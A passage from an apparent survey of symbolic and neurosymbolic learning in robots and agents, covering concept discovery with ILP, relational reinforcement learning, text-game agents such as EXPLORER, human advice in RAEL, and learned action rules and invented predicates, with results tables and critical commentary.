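Everything to the left of the second ⊨ is known before learning starts, so Progol can work out what follows from it. Suppose that B contains the seven facts about the seat and e is c(s,l1,l2,l3). The simple statements that follow from B and "not e" are the seven facts and "not e" itself. Progol denies this whole list. The denial means that either e is true or at least one of the seven facts is false, which is the same as the rule "e if all seven facts hold". Progol then replaces the names with variables:

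```
c(S,A,B,C) ← seat(S), leg(A), leg(B), leg(C),
             on(S,A), on(S,B), on(S,C)
```

This is the most specific rule that explains the example. Progol then searches the rule's generalisations, starting with the most general, for one that also fits the other examples.

A second seat in the group has the same parts, but its graph links the seat to only the first two legs. A rule that covers both seats must drop on(S,C). Without negative examples, Progol could drop all the other conditions too. The robot has no teacher to provide negatives, so ADC uses clauses from other groups and also makes its own by deleting parts of the positives. From the first seat it makes seven: one without links, one without objects, and five with only one or two of the three links. ADC leaves out a sixth of this last kind because it is identical to the second seat.

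These invented negatives replace a teacher's judgement. They build in the assumption that anything with fewer links than the robot has seen is not an instance, and ADC drops this assumption only when it meets a counterexample. If Progol can't find a rule for the enlarged group, ADC puts the new subgraph in its own group.

Two rules from the furniture test show a learned concept becoming part of another. The paper shortens the arguments of c7 to one where it appears in a body:

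```
c7(S,L,M) ← seat(S), leg(L), on(S,L), leg(M), on(S,M)
c8(S,N)   ← c7(S), leg(N), on(S,N)
```

The first rule describes a seat on two legs and the second adds a third leg. A computer scientist who reviewed the rules labelled c8 "stool", although the furniture scenes contained no stools. The rule presumably came from parts of chairs, and the idea of a stool came from the reviewer.

### Floors, polygons and furniture

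Tenorio-González and Morales tested ADC in three domains. For the floors, a person steered a simulated Pioneer 2 robot with a laser sensor through five floor plans. Its only predicates were wall and touches. The polygon and furniture tests used no robot. The researchers drew up the graphs themselves, five of geometric figures and four based on a real reading room.

On the floors, ADC found a concept that users recognised as "room":

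```
c1(V,W,X,Y,Z) ← wall(V), wall(W), touches(V,W),
                wall(X), touches(W,X),
                wall(Y), touches(X,Y),
                wall(Z), touches(Y,Z)
```

The fifth wall probably comes from a doorway that splits one side of a rectangular room in two. The rule does not require the five walls to be different, so taken literally it also holds for two walls that meet in a corner. Tenorio-González and Morales explain that the robot's sensors pick out five separate walls before the robot applies the rule. So part of the concept is in the sensing software, and someone reading the rule would not see it.

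ADC also found tables, chairs, lamps on tables, triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons. It relied heavily on the predicates it was given. Its definitions of a table and a footstool are identical except that one has flat_board where the other has footrest, a predicate the designers had reserved for the tops of footstools. The rule for squares requires four lines and right angles but not equal lengths, so it fits any rectangle. The triangle rule requires angles of 60 degrees, so it excludes every triangle that isn't equilateral.

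The researchers then asked one computer scientist and ten people with no computer science background to name the concepts they saw in the same material and to judge the ones ADC had found. The last column includes only concepts that at least six of the ten accepted.

| Domain | ADC's concepts | Expert's concepts | Concepts in common | ADC concepts the expert accepted | ADC concepts most non-experts accepted |
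|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floors | 16 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Polygons | 34 | 16 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Furniture | 24 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 4 |

Across the three domains, the expert accepted 33 of the 74 concepts and the non-experts accepted 12. Tenorio-González and Morales suggest that the non-experts had trouble with logical notation and with definitions built on other definitions. They may be right, but the non-experts saw the concepts as clauses, so we can't tell from the test whether they rejected a concept because the notation was unfamiliar or because the concept was unhelpful.

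A further test applied the rules to new scenes that the expert had labelled.

| Domain | ADC's labels that matched the expert's | Expert's labels for shared concepts that ADC matched | All the expert's labels that ADC matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floors | 19 of 20 | 19 of 24 | 19 of 29 |
| Polygons | 22 of 23 | 22 of 23 | 22 of 43 |
| Furniture | 10 of 14 | 10 of 17 | 10 of 27 |

When ADC applied a label, it was usually right about rooms and polygons but less reliable about furniture. The last column is lower because it includes concepts that ADC never formed. On the floors, ADC never formed the concept of a hallway, because a hallway is an empty space and ADC's graphs could not represent one.

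### Whether recurring patterns deserve concepts

ADC is based on the assumption that the patterns worth naming are the ones that recur. The new floor plans give this some support, since a pattern common in five buildings also identified rooms in others. But ADC also produced "room with wall" and "two triangles", and Tenorio-González and Morales acknowledge that some of its concepts have no apparent use. Compression also works against rare patterns. A wheeled robot needs the concept of a stairwell more than it needs "two triangles", but naming a stairwell that appears once on a floor saves no space in the graph.

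Cook and Holder had already recognised that the pattern that compresses the data most may not be the one a scientist wants. They let users add rules that favour certain patterns, such as compact ones or circuit parts that drive the rest of the circuit. Such rules can improve the choice, but they again rely on the designer's judgement about what matters.

The restricted form of ADC's rules causes other problems. ADC cannot learn recursive rules, which refer to themselves, so it cannot define a single concept that covers rows of rooms of every length. Instead, it has one concept for four connected rooms and another for two rooms joined to a set of four. It also cannot use negation, so it cannot specify that a stool has no back, and its "stool" rule also fits chairs. Each pattern must be connected, and the search slows down as the vocabulary and the environment grow. Tenorio-González and Morales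 did not test whether the concepts help a robot navigate or handle objects, leaving that to future work.

### Choosing where to explore

Their next system, described in *Automatic discovery of concepts and actions* (Tenorio-González and Morales, 2018), did use its concepts to act. It combined ADC with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. The robot describes each situation by the learned concepts that hold in it. Once it has learned a reliable way to reach a goal, it stores the sequence of situations and actions as a single new action.

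The robot also chooses its own route. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, it gets a bonus for visiting situations that are neither too strange nor too familiar. Researchers call this sort of internal reward intrinsic motivation. With the paper's settings, the bonus is

```
bonus = 1/(1 + e^(8(0.3 − n))) − 1/(1 + e^(12(1.2 − n)))
n = 1.7 × visits to this situation / visits to the most visited one
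```

The bonus is about 0.26 for a situation visited a tenth as often as the most visited one, 0.97 for one visited half as often, and almost zero for the most visited one. As visits increase, the bonus rises and then falls more quickly, which moves the robot on from familiar places. The bonus stops once the robot has explored a situation enough. A random event that happens once earns only a small bonus, so it does not distract the robot for long.

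In one test, a simulated Nao, a small humanoid robot, had to find a green wall hidden behind red balls. It learned that it could push the balls aside and that blue objects stayed put. A simplified version of its rule for a movable object is:

```
movable(X) ← red(X), in_front_of_robot(X), moves_when_pushed(X)
```

The rule includes red because every movable object in the room was red. It is narrow, like Golem's rule about unstable objects, and would not apply to a blue ball even if the robot had just pushed it across the room.

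In the second test, the robot learned to place objects on a blue box. Tenorio-González and Morales describe this as discovering that square objects make stable bases, but the learned rules refer only to the blue box. The robot never formed the concept of an object on the red box because it had rarely tried placing one there.

The first task took the robot an average of about 6 hours 23 minutes with the bonus and 6 hours 45 minutes without it, though the times varied much less with the bonus. When the researchers supplied the descriptions of situations, the robot needed 1 hour 21 minutes with the bonus, so forming its own concepts made learning take almost five times as long. The robot formed 153 concepts on average, while the stored solution printed in the paper uses four. Tenorio-González and Morales mention these "superfluous discoveries" and call for ways to filter them out.

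### Concepts from an instructor

An instructor can do the filtering, as in *Characterizing an Analogical Concept Memory for Newellian Cognitive Architectures* (Mohan, Klenk and colleagues, 2020). The paper describes a concept memory built for Soar, a general framework for agents that choose actions by applying if-then rules to what they perceive and remember. An instructor arranges objects on a simulated table and describes them while the agent, AILEEN, watches. When AILEEN cannot interpret a word, it creates a concept and stores the scene as an example.

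Suppose the instructor shows AILEEN a red cylinder and calls it red, then does the same with a red cube. The memory lines up the facts about the two objects by analogy, pairing each fact about one with at most one fact about the other. It merges them into a generalised object and records how often each fact held:

| Fact about the object | Probability |
|---|---|
| its colour looks red | 1.0 |
| it is a cube | 0.5 |
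| it is a cylinder | 0.5 |

Only facts with a probability above 0.6 belong to the concept, so the concept excludes shape. When AILEEN later sees a box that looks red, the memory compares the box with the generalised object. If the match is close enough, AILEEN concludes that the word "red" applies to the box. The vision system could already distinguish five colours and four shapes, so AILEEN only had to learn which word goes with which percept.

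AILEEN stores an example only when it fails to understand the instructor. Its average score over ten trials for recognising colours and shapes was perfect by the fifteenth lesson, and it did not apply words to the wrong objects. It also learned spatial relations such as "left of", and it learned from demonstrations how to move one object relative to another. For an action, the memory predicts the next state, such as the robot holding the object, and AILEEN plans how to reach that state.

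With an instructor, AILEEN avoids ADC's surplus of concepts, but it learns only what the instructor chooses to teach. Its concepts also depend on the examples it is shown. If the instructor had shown two red cubes, being a cube would have had a probability of 1.0 and become part of "red". Mohan and colleagues note that AILEEN learns "move left" and "move above" as separate concepts, and cannot yet combine a general "move" with the relations it knows.

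### What later robots do differently

More recent systems rely less on recurrence and on predicates with fixed meanings. In *GRAIL* (2026), a large language model supplies a rough version of a relation such as "left of", and the agent adjusts it while playing a video game. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" came to require being level with the ladder as well as to one side of it. The agent's policy still consists of logical rules. *HiMaCon* (2025) finds concepts in unlabelled demonstrations of robots handling objects, but stores them as learned numerical representations instead of predicates with rules.

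In *Recover, Discover, Plan*, Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026) select concepts by their usefulness for planning rather than their frequency. Their system, ReSYNC, looks for new concepts after a plan fails. If a robot cannot pick up a hammer because the drawer is closed, it first learns by trial and error to pull the drawer open. It then needs a predicate that lets its planner use this skill elsewhere. The robot's experience fits "the drawer is open" and "the hammer is in an open drawer" equally well, so ReSYNC simulates more cases that distinguish the two, such as an open drawer with nothing in it. It chooses a set of the candidate predicates that makes planning efficient.

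A few failures can therefore justify adding a concept, even one that is rare in the environment. In unfamiliar versions of the first drawer task, ReSYNC succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 1% for a robot that had the same recovery skill but used it only after failing. ReSYNC also worked on a real robot arm that inserted Lego blocks into a tower.

People still provide the initial concepts and skills, along with a series of training tasks designed to cause failures. ReSYNC's concepts are also harder to inspect than ADC's. A person can read in the planner's rules that an action requires the drawer to be open, but a neural network decides whether a particular drawer counts as open, and no readable clause explains how.

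## Agents that learn which action to take

ReSYNC and the BDI agents learn from plans that fail, so they need plans, or a program that makes plans, before they can learn. An agent can also start without plans and learn from rewards which action to take in each situation. If it describes situations in logic, it can state what it learns as rules about kinds of objects, and these rules also apply to objects it has never handled.

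### Rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Nobody tells it which action was right. It looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. Many methods estimate the value of each action in each state, written Q(s,a). This is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. If an action always has the same result, its value is

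```
Q(s,a) = r + γ × (the highest value of any action in the next state)
```

where r is the immediate reward. The agent starts with arbitrary estimates and uses this equation to correct them as it gains experience. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries a random one in case there is something better.

Suppose a robot faces a tower of four blocks, with a on b, b on c, and c on d. Its goal is to have every block on the floor. It can move one block at a time, and only if that block has nothing on top of it. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

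| Blocks still resting on others | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c | move c to the floor | 1 |
| b and c | move b to the floor | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| a, b and c | move a to the floor | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

The simplest learner keeps a table with an entry for every action in every state. Four blocks can form 73 arrangements, but ten can form almost 59 million, and an entry for one arrangement gives the agent no information about any other.

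### Two kinds of tree

In 1998, Sašo Džeroski, Luc De Raedt and Hendrik Blockeel introduced relational reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with logic. The agent describes a state with facts such as on(a,b) and clear(a), and an action with a term such as move(a,floor). It then learns a logical decision tree like those Guerra-Hernández's agents use for the contexts of plans, but with values in the leaves. The learner picks the tests that best separate high-value actions from low-value ones, and repeats the process as the agent's estimates improve.

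A test in a logical tree can introduce a variable, as in "is some block P on another block?" If the answer is yes, tests further down that branch can refer to P. If the answer is no, there is no such block, so tests on the "no" branch cannot mention it. For the four blocks, the part of the tree that covers moves from a tower to the floor might look like this:

```
move(X,floor)
is some other block P also on a block?
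  no  → 1
  yes → is a third block R, besides X and P, on a block?
          no  → 0.9
          yes → 0.81
```

A fifth block requires another test and a leaf with the value 0.729. A sixth requires one more of each, and every new test has to mention one more block than the test before it. The tree grows because a value depends on the number of steps to the goal, which the robot does not need to know to choose well. A second tree can therefore leave out the values and only separate optimal actions from the rest:

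```
move(X,Y)
is Y the floor?
  yes → optimal
  no  → not optimal
```

This tree is correct for any number of blocks, as long as the robot cannot move a block from one part of the floor to another. The agent gets its training examples from the first tree. In each state it has visited, it labels the actions with the highest value as optimal and all others as non-optimal.

The agent can also represent its goal as a relation. If the task is to put a on b, the agent receives the fact goal_on(a,b), and its tree begins with the test goal_on(A,B). Later tests check whether A or B is clear. The tests don't name particular blocks, so the agent can use the same tree when the task changes to putting c on d.

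### From small worlds to larger ones

Values learned with a few blocks can mislead an agent that faces more. Suppose the robot has learned exact values for four blocks and now faces six, four of which rest on others. Moving one of those four to the floor is worth 0.729, and moving it onto another block is worth 0.656. But the robot never saw more than three stacked blocks in training, so its tree gives 0.81 for the move to the floor. It also gives 0.81 for the move onto another block, the value of that move when two blocks are stacked. Because the two values are equal, the robot may shuffle blocks between towers. With the second tree, it would still move every block to the floor.

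In the blocks world, Džeroski and his colleagues found that agents could apply what they had learned to more complex situations. Trees of optimal actions also generalized better than trees of values to other numbers of blocks. However, unstacking is an easy case, because one test identifies every good move.

*Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) gives conditions under which a policy works for any number of objects. Its method starts from a solved problem, works backwards from the goal to find what each action was for, and replaces the named objects with variables. One main condition is that the agent can achieve the parts of the goal independently and in any order. Delivering several parcels would meet this condition, but building a tower in a fixed order would not, because the lower blocks must be placed first.

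Rules from a small world can also help a neural network learn in a larger one. Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a grid game in which an agent must find a key, open a door of the same colour and reach a green square. In small grids, an agent can learn a rule such as:

```
pickup(X) ← key(X), door(Y), samecolor(X,Y)
```

In a larger grid, a new agent is more likely to try the actions that the rules recommend, and it adjusts its value estimates in their favour. Because the rules may be wrong, a confidence setting limits their influence, which also declines as training continues. Veronese and colleagues report that this method performs better than reward machines, an established method that uses a logical description of the task to guide the agent through its subgoals. The neural network still holds the final policy, though,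 so the rules show what guided the agent's training and may not match what it does afterwards.

### A rule and its exception

In *EXPLORER* (Basu, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024), the rules determine which action the agent takes. EXPLORER plays text games, in which it reads a description of its surroundings and picks a command. In one set of games, TextWorld Commonsense, it has to tidy a house and earns rewards for putting objects where they belong.

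During the first episode, EXPLORER has no rules, so a neural network picks its actions. Suppose that it puts an apple in the fridge and receives a reward. EXPLORER extracts the nouns from the game's text, turns them into predicates and stores the action as a positive example. Actions that earn nothing become negative examples. After the episode, an ILP program learns a rule:

```
insert(X,fridge) ← apple(X)
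```

In a later episode, EXPLORER applies the rule to a rotten apple and earns nothing. It keeps the rule but adds an exception, where ab stands for "abnormal":

```
insert(X,fridge) ← apple(X), not ab(X)
ab(X) ← rotten(X)
```

This is an ASP default, so EXPLORER can still act when the game has not mentioned the apple's condition. The learner accepts an exception only if it covers fewer examples than the default does.

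A single failure may have several possible explanations, just as being red and resting on a ball both accounted for the objects that fell. *AGEL-Comp* (2026) deals with this problem by searching the agent's memory for a nearly identical situation that ended well. Suppose that an agent loses ten health points in a place that contains a fire and a coin. If it remembers a similar place with a coin but no fire, where it came to no harm, it can blame the fire. An ILP program then generalises:

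```
causes_damage(X) ← is_harmful(X)
```

The comparison is a sensible way to find the cause, but the general rule depends heavily on the background knowledge. The agent already had the fact is_harmful(fire), which is very close to the concept it was supposed to learn.

### From apples to fruit

EXPLORER's rule about apples doesn't help it with an orange. To extend the rule, EXPLORER looks up broader categories in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. WordNet lists an apple as a kind of fruit, and fruit falls under wider categories in turn. A category that is too broad would send furniture to the fridge, so EXPLORER scores each candidate by its information gain:

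```
gain = p1 × (log2(p1/(p1 + n1)) − log2(p0/(p0 + n0)))
```

Here p0 and n0 are the numbers of positive and negative examples that the rule covers before the learner adds the category, and p1 and n1 are the numbers it covers afterwards. Suppose EXPLORER has earned rewards for putting an apple, an orange, a pear and some milk in the fridge, and nothing for flour, sugar, a shirt and a hat. A rule without conditions covers all eight examples.

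| Category | Positives covered | Negatives covered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| fruit | 3 | 0 | 3.00 |
| food | 4 | 2 | 1.66 |

EXPLORER would choose fruit and add insert(X,fridge) ← fruit(X) to its rules, so it would put a plum in the fridge although it has never handled one. The general rule also needs the exception, since a rotten apple is still a fruit. The score works only if the agent has made some mistakes. Without negative examples, both logarithms are zero, so every category has a gain of zero and the score cannot distinguish fruit from living things. Basu and colleagues mention that EXPLORER sometimes has no negative examples when it learns its rules.

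When several rules lead to different actions, EXPLORER uses the one with the highest confidence. An ordinary rule's confidence is the share of its uses that earned a reward. A general rule gets up to one extra point, depending on how close the object and the category are in WordNet. In one set of learned rules, "headgear goes on the hat rack" had a confidence of 1.8, "dairy products go in the fridge" had 1.54 and "structures go in the fridge" had 0.6. A person can immediately see that the rule about structures is a mistake, which would be much harder to find in a neural network. However, because an ordinary rule can never score above 1, a general rule with a mixed record can override a specific rule that has always worked.

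If no rule applies, or if the recommended command is not available in the game, EXPLORER's neural network chooses the action. In one example, EXPLORER had no rule for sugar, so the network chose where to put it. The rules explain only some of EXPLORER's actions, so a reader needs to know which part of the system chose each one.

### EXPLORER's scores

Basu and colleagues trained each agent for 100 episodes of at most 50 steps, then tested it on games with objects and locations from training and on games with new ones. The scores below are the share of available points that each agent earned. The neural agent is the type of network that EXPLORER uses to explore. "Selected categories" means that EXPLORER used information gain to choose categories from up to three levels of WordNet, and "all categories" means that it used every category within those levels.

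| Games | Neural agent | EXPLORER without categories | With selected categories | With all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, easy | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Familiar, medium | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Familiar, hard | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Unfamiliar, easy | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Unfamiliar, medium | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Unfamiliar, hard | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

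The hard games, which have more objects or more rooms, provide the best evidence for EXPLORER. The neural agent's score halved when the objects were unfamiliar, while EXPLORER with categories kept most of its score. Categories also raised EXPLORER's score on unfamiliar objects at every difficulty level.

The logic-based agent is weak on the medium games. Basu and colleagues attribute its low scores on unfamiliar medium games to new locations, such as a clothes drier in place of a clothes line. Location names are already high up in WordNet, so broadening them produces many wrong matches. But the neural agent also outscored it on medium games with familiar objects and locations, and new locations do not explain that result.

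The problem may be partly the quality of the network that explores. When Basu and colleagues replaced it with BiKE, a stronger neural agent, the combined system did better than BiKE alone at all three levels, with the largest margins on unfamiliar objects. In a second set of games, about cooking, EXPLORER beat two neural agents at each of four levels without using categories. The absolute margin was small at the third level, where EXPLORER scored 0.34 and the better neural agent scored 0.25.

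### Advice from a person

All these learners have trouble when rewards are scarce. If reaching the goal takes a long series of correct moves, an agent exploring at random may never get there, and then it has nothing to learn from. In 2004, Kurt Driessens and Sašo Džeroski added guidance to relational reinforcement learning to address this problem. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) describes RAEL, an agent that decides when to ask for advice.

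RAEL learns the values of actions with logical trees. It uses a series of them, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. A person can read any one tree, but the policy depends on the sum, which is harder to follow than the single trees of the blocks world. After each round of training, RAEL plays some test games and finds the state in which it was least certain what to do. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

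```
H(s) = −Σ_a π(a|s) × log π(a|s)
```

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 1 when the agent is evenly split between two actions and about 0.47 when it favours one by 90% to 10%. RAEL shows the state with the highest entropy to an expert, who names the preferred action and can also point out which facts matter.

In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. One uncertain state contained eight facts about the positions of two divers, the submarine's direction and its oxygen. The expert advised moving up and identified low oxygen as the only relevant fact. RAEL stored this advice for every state with low oxygen, wherever the divers were. If the expert had given only the action, RAEL would have tied the advice to all eight facts and might have had to query the expert again when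 a diver moved.

RAEL follows stored advice only some of the time, so it can still discover that the advice is poor. When it follows the advice, it raises the value of the recommended action slightly above the values of all the others. This backfired in Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. Before training, the researchers gave the agent a rule to go up whenever it was on a ladder. The agent learned to climb down so that it could climb up again, because the rule had inflated the value of going up. Golivand and colleagues conclude that an agent in a simple environment may do better without advice.

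The researchers allowed three questions in Kangaroo and five in Seaquest. After 300,000 training steps, RAEL averaged a total reward per game (return) of 55 in Kangaroo and 110 in Seaquest. With advice about actions but not about relevant facts, the returns were 51 and 40. A purely neural agent scored zero in both games. NUDGE, whose logical policy learns by gradient descent, scored zero in Kangaroo and about 20 in Seaquest. The neural agent and NUDGE received no advice and usually need millions of steps, so the comparison shows that RAEL learns quickly, but not that it would still score higher after longer training. The researchers had also removed hazards such as thrown coconuts and missiles.

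They also asked GPT-5, a large language model, to write rules for playing each game well, and measured how many of those rules each learned policy satisfied.

| Advice | Kangaroo with a monkey as a threat | Simplified Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 21% |
| Preferred action only | 75% | 44% |
| Preferred action and relevant facts | 100% | 75% |

Golivand and colleagues call this measure policy fidelity, but it compares the agent with outside rules and does not test how well any rules describe the agent. Expert advice to surface when oxygen is low is also likely to raise the submarine's score on a reference rule about oxygen. A high score does not guarantee good play. In the version of Kangaroo without threats, agents given advice in advance satisfied all three reference rules despite the trouble with the ladder. The score fell to two out of three only when the researchers combined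 the advice with extra rewards for progress.

*Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a successor from two of the same research groups, uses a less demanding form of guidance. It trains an agent on recordings of a person playing Atari games, including where the person looked. The agent learns to copy the player instead of seeking rewards. This system, called GRAIL, is different from the program of the same name that adjusts relations such as "left of".

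A neural network first estimates the probability of each fact, such as close(player,enemy). A second network predicts where a person would look and gives each object a share of the gaze. If the player's share is 0.5 and the enemy's is 0.2, a fact that mentions both has a gaze score of 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6. The system multiplies the fact's probability by this score, so an estimate of 0.9 becomes 0.54. Facts about objects that a person would ignore end up with values close to zero and have little effect on the choice of action.

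| Game | Neural agent | Logical agent without gaze | Logical agent with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 306 | 2,519 | 6,308 |
| Seaquest | 139 | 454 | 502 |
| Freeway | 29.7 | 24.6 | 30.0 |

The scores are averages over 50 runs. Gaze made a large difference in Asterix, but the gain in Seaquest was small compared with the variation between runs. In Freeway, all the agents were close to the maximum. The agent with gaze did better with a tenth of the recordings than the logical agent without gaze did with all of them. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that gaze stops the agent from learning accidental patterns in the recordings, such as an object that often happens to be on the screen when the player moves left.

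This agent learns less of its policy than EXPLORER or RAEL does. Prabhakar and colleagues wrote the predicates and rules for each game by hand, and training only adjusts the weight of each rule.

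## Agents that learn what their actions do

The agents in the previous section learn which actions earn rewards in a particular task. If a robot has learned to unstack blocks and then has to build a tower, its rules about good actions are of little use. But its knowledge of what its actions do still holds, and it can use that knowledge to plan for the new goal. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2007), in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, describe a learner that acquires this knowledge as rules and invents some of the predicates the rules need. They tested it in a simulation with realistic physics, where blocks vary in size, stacks sometimes fall over and the robot's gripper is unreliable.

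### Rules with uncertain outcomes

An action rule consists of an action, the context in which the rule applies, and a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Pasula and colleagues give this example for picking up a block that rests on another block:

```
pickup(X)
  other object:  Y, where block(Y), on(X,Y)
  context:       the gripper is empty, height(Y) < 10
  outcomes:      0.7  inhand(X), not on(X,Y), clear(Y)
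                 0.1  no change
                 0.2  noise
```

The action names only X, and the rule identifies Y by its relation to X. The rule applies only if exactly one object fits the description of Y. When it applies, the robot has a 70% chance of ending up with X in its gripper and nothing on Y. Anything an outcome leaves out stays as it was, so the agent needs no extra rules about the other stacks.

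The noise outcome gives the total probability of everything else that might happen, without describing it. A toppling stack can land in a huge number of arrangements, and a rule that listed them all would be useless for planning. A default rule applies when no other rule does. It predicts that either nothing will change or something unspecified will.

### Trading accuracy against length

The learner works from a record of actions, with the state before and after each one. It gives a set of rules this score:

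```
score = Σ log P(what happened) − 0.5 × (number of literals in the rules)
```

The sum runs over all the recorded actions, and P is the probability that the rules assigned to the actual result. The logarithm is zero when P is 1 and becomes more negative as P falls. Each literal lowers the score by half a point, so an extra condition raises the score only if it increases the sum by more than that. Treating a result as noise lowers the score by at least seven points, because the learner multiplies the probability of noise by one ten-millionth.

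Pasula and colleagues illustrate the search with three attempts to put a held block on a block X. In the first two attempts, another block was already on X, and the held block landed once on that block and once on the table. In the third, nothing was on X, and the held block landed on it.

| Rules | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the default rule, with every result as noise | −21.0 |
| One rule for all three attempts, with the landing on the other block as noise | −10.4 |
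| A rule for when another block is on X, with the third attempt as noise | −10.1 |
| The same rule, plus one for when X is clear | −4.6 |

In the last row, the rules give the first two results a probability of 0.5 each, which lowers the score by 0.3 points per result, and they predict the third with certainty. The two rules contain eight literals, which subtract four points. The learner reached this set by repeatedly making the change that raised the score most, such as adding a rule or dropping a condition. It stops when no single change raises the score, so it can miss a better set that is several changes away.

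### Inventing "nothing is on X"

The last rule in the example uses the predicate clear, which designers of blocks worlds usually supply. The learner can also build it from on. It takes literals from its current vocabulary and applies a few operations to them, such as adding "for some Y", chaining a relation or counting objects. It then learns rules with the larger vocabulary, keeps the new predicates that appear in those rules, and builds further predicates from them. In the blocks simulation it arrived at these definitions, among others:

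```
clear(X)       there is no Y such that on(Y,X)
inhand(X)      X is a block, and there is no Y such that on(X,Y)
above(X,Y)     a chain of one or more "on" relations leads from X to Y
topstack(X,Y)  above(X,Y) and clear(X)
height(X)      the number of objects Y such that above(X,Y)
```

The definition of inhand doesn't mention the gripper. It works because a block in this world that rests on nothing can only be in the gripper, and it would fail in a world where blocks could also hang from ceiling hooks.

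Pasula and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty from the score for each concept the rules use, so that the learner does not invent a predicate for every oddity in its data. A context can only list literals, so it needs a predicate, clear, to express "there is no Y such that on(Y,X)". Suppose nothing else in the vocabulary distinguishes the third attempt from the first two. Without clear, any rule for the third attempt would also cover the first two, and the learner allows only one rule per recorded situation, so the score would stay at −10.1. With clear, the score is −4.6, so the learner would keep the concept if the penalty were less than 5.5 points. ADC, the exploring robot's system, would have named a pattern because it recurred often, whereas this learner keeps a concept only if it improves predictions.

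Pasula and colleagues measured prediction errors only in simpler worlds, where they had written the true rules themselves and the vocabulary was fixed. In those worlds, rules with variables predicted better than rules about named objects. The physics simulator had no true rules to compare with, so they tested the invented concepts by having the agent plan. Its reward was the average height of the blocks, which encouraged it to build stacks.

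An agent that did nothing earned 9.2 on average, and a person directing the gripper earned 16.2. The agent with invented concepts came close to the person's score. It did about as well as an agent with handwritten concepts, and slightly better when there was little training data. An agent with the usual blocks-world predicates, but without above, topstack and height, did no better than doing nothing. An agent with all the handwritten concepts but no noise outcomes also did no better than doing nothing, because its rules had to account for every accident in the data.

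The learned rules also contain information that a designer might not have expected. For example, one rule gives an 80% chance that when the robot tries to pick up a small block sitting on another block, the gripper will lift both. A person who reads this rule can correct a plan that depends on lifting only the small one.

These results depend on very favourable data. The researchers generated random situations and made sure that the action could have an effect in about half of them, so the agent did not have to find informative situations for itself. It also received error-free facts from the simulator about what was on what. Pasula and colleagues call the assumption of perfect observation "ultimately indefensible". A robot with a camera has to work out from an image whether one block is on another.

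### Predicates proposed by a vision-language model

Recent systems use a vision-language model for this, which is a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text. The robot that Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *VisualPredicator*, describe starts with motor skills such as Pick and Place, the positions of objects, camera images, and the predicates that it needs to state its goals. It does not know when its skills will work. It learns this in a loop:

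1. The robot plans with its current predicates and rules, carries out the plans, and records where each skill succeeded or failed.
2. If its results have stopped improving, a vision-language model proposes new predicates and writes a short Python program for each.
3. A search program starts with the goal predicates and adds candidates one at a time. It learns provisional action rules for each set of predicates and gives the set a score.
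4. The robot learns its action rules again with the best set and returns to the first step.

The model gets three kinds of prompt. In the first, it is given states in which a skill worked and states in which it failed, and must propose a property that separates them. In the second, it is given states before and after an action and must describe what changed. In the third, it must propose logical extensions of the predicates that the robot already has. Liang and colleagues added the second kind because the models often could not find the difference between successes and failures in images of a simulation.

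The third step scores the rules by the share of recorded attempts they classify correctly, which means permitting a skill where it succeeded and forbidding it where it failed. The score also slightly favours fewer predicates. Once the robot has found enough successful plans, the score takes into account how efficiently the robot can plan. In one run on a coffee-making task, the robot began with 800 failed plans. After eight rounds it had no failures and had kept nine of the 46 predicates the model had proposed.

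The resulting action rules are simpler than those of Pasula and colleagues, since each has a single definite outcome and no probabilities. In a world called Balance, for example, the robot learned:

```
TurnMachineOn
  context:  BlocksDistributedEvenly(plate1, plate2)
  outcome:  MachineOn
```

Nobody had told the robot that the machine starts only if the two plates hold the same number of blocks.

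The robot also has to avoid contexts that are too strict, which are hard for BDI agents to correct. While the robot learns with one cup, the jug may be in the coffee machine every time the robot pours successfully. An earlier method kept every condition that all the successes shared, so it required the jug to be in the machine for pouring. With several cups, the robot then returned the jug to the machine before filling each one, which almost doubled the length of the plan. Liang and colleagues instead look for the simplest context that separates successes from failures, which in this case requires only that the jug contain coffee.

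### Success rates in five simulated worlds

The robot trained on 5 to 20 tasks in each world, and the researchers then tested it on 50 tasks with more objects. They repeated the whole process five times. The table shows the percentage of test tasks the robot solved.

| World | Task | Invented predicates | Invented from object features only | No invention | Handwritten predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
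| Cover | put blocks on marked areas | 100 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| Blocks | build towers | 96 | 7 | 1 | 94 |
| Cover Heavy | as Cover, with some blocks too heavy to lift | 97 | 46 | 37 | 100 |
| Coffee | make coffee and fill cups | 65 | 68 | 0 | 99 |
| Balance | start a machine by balancing blocks | 100 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

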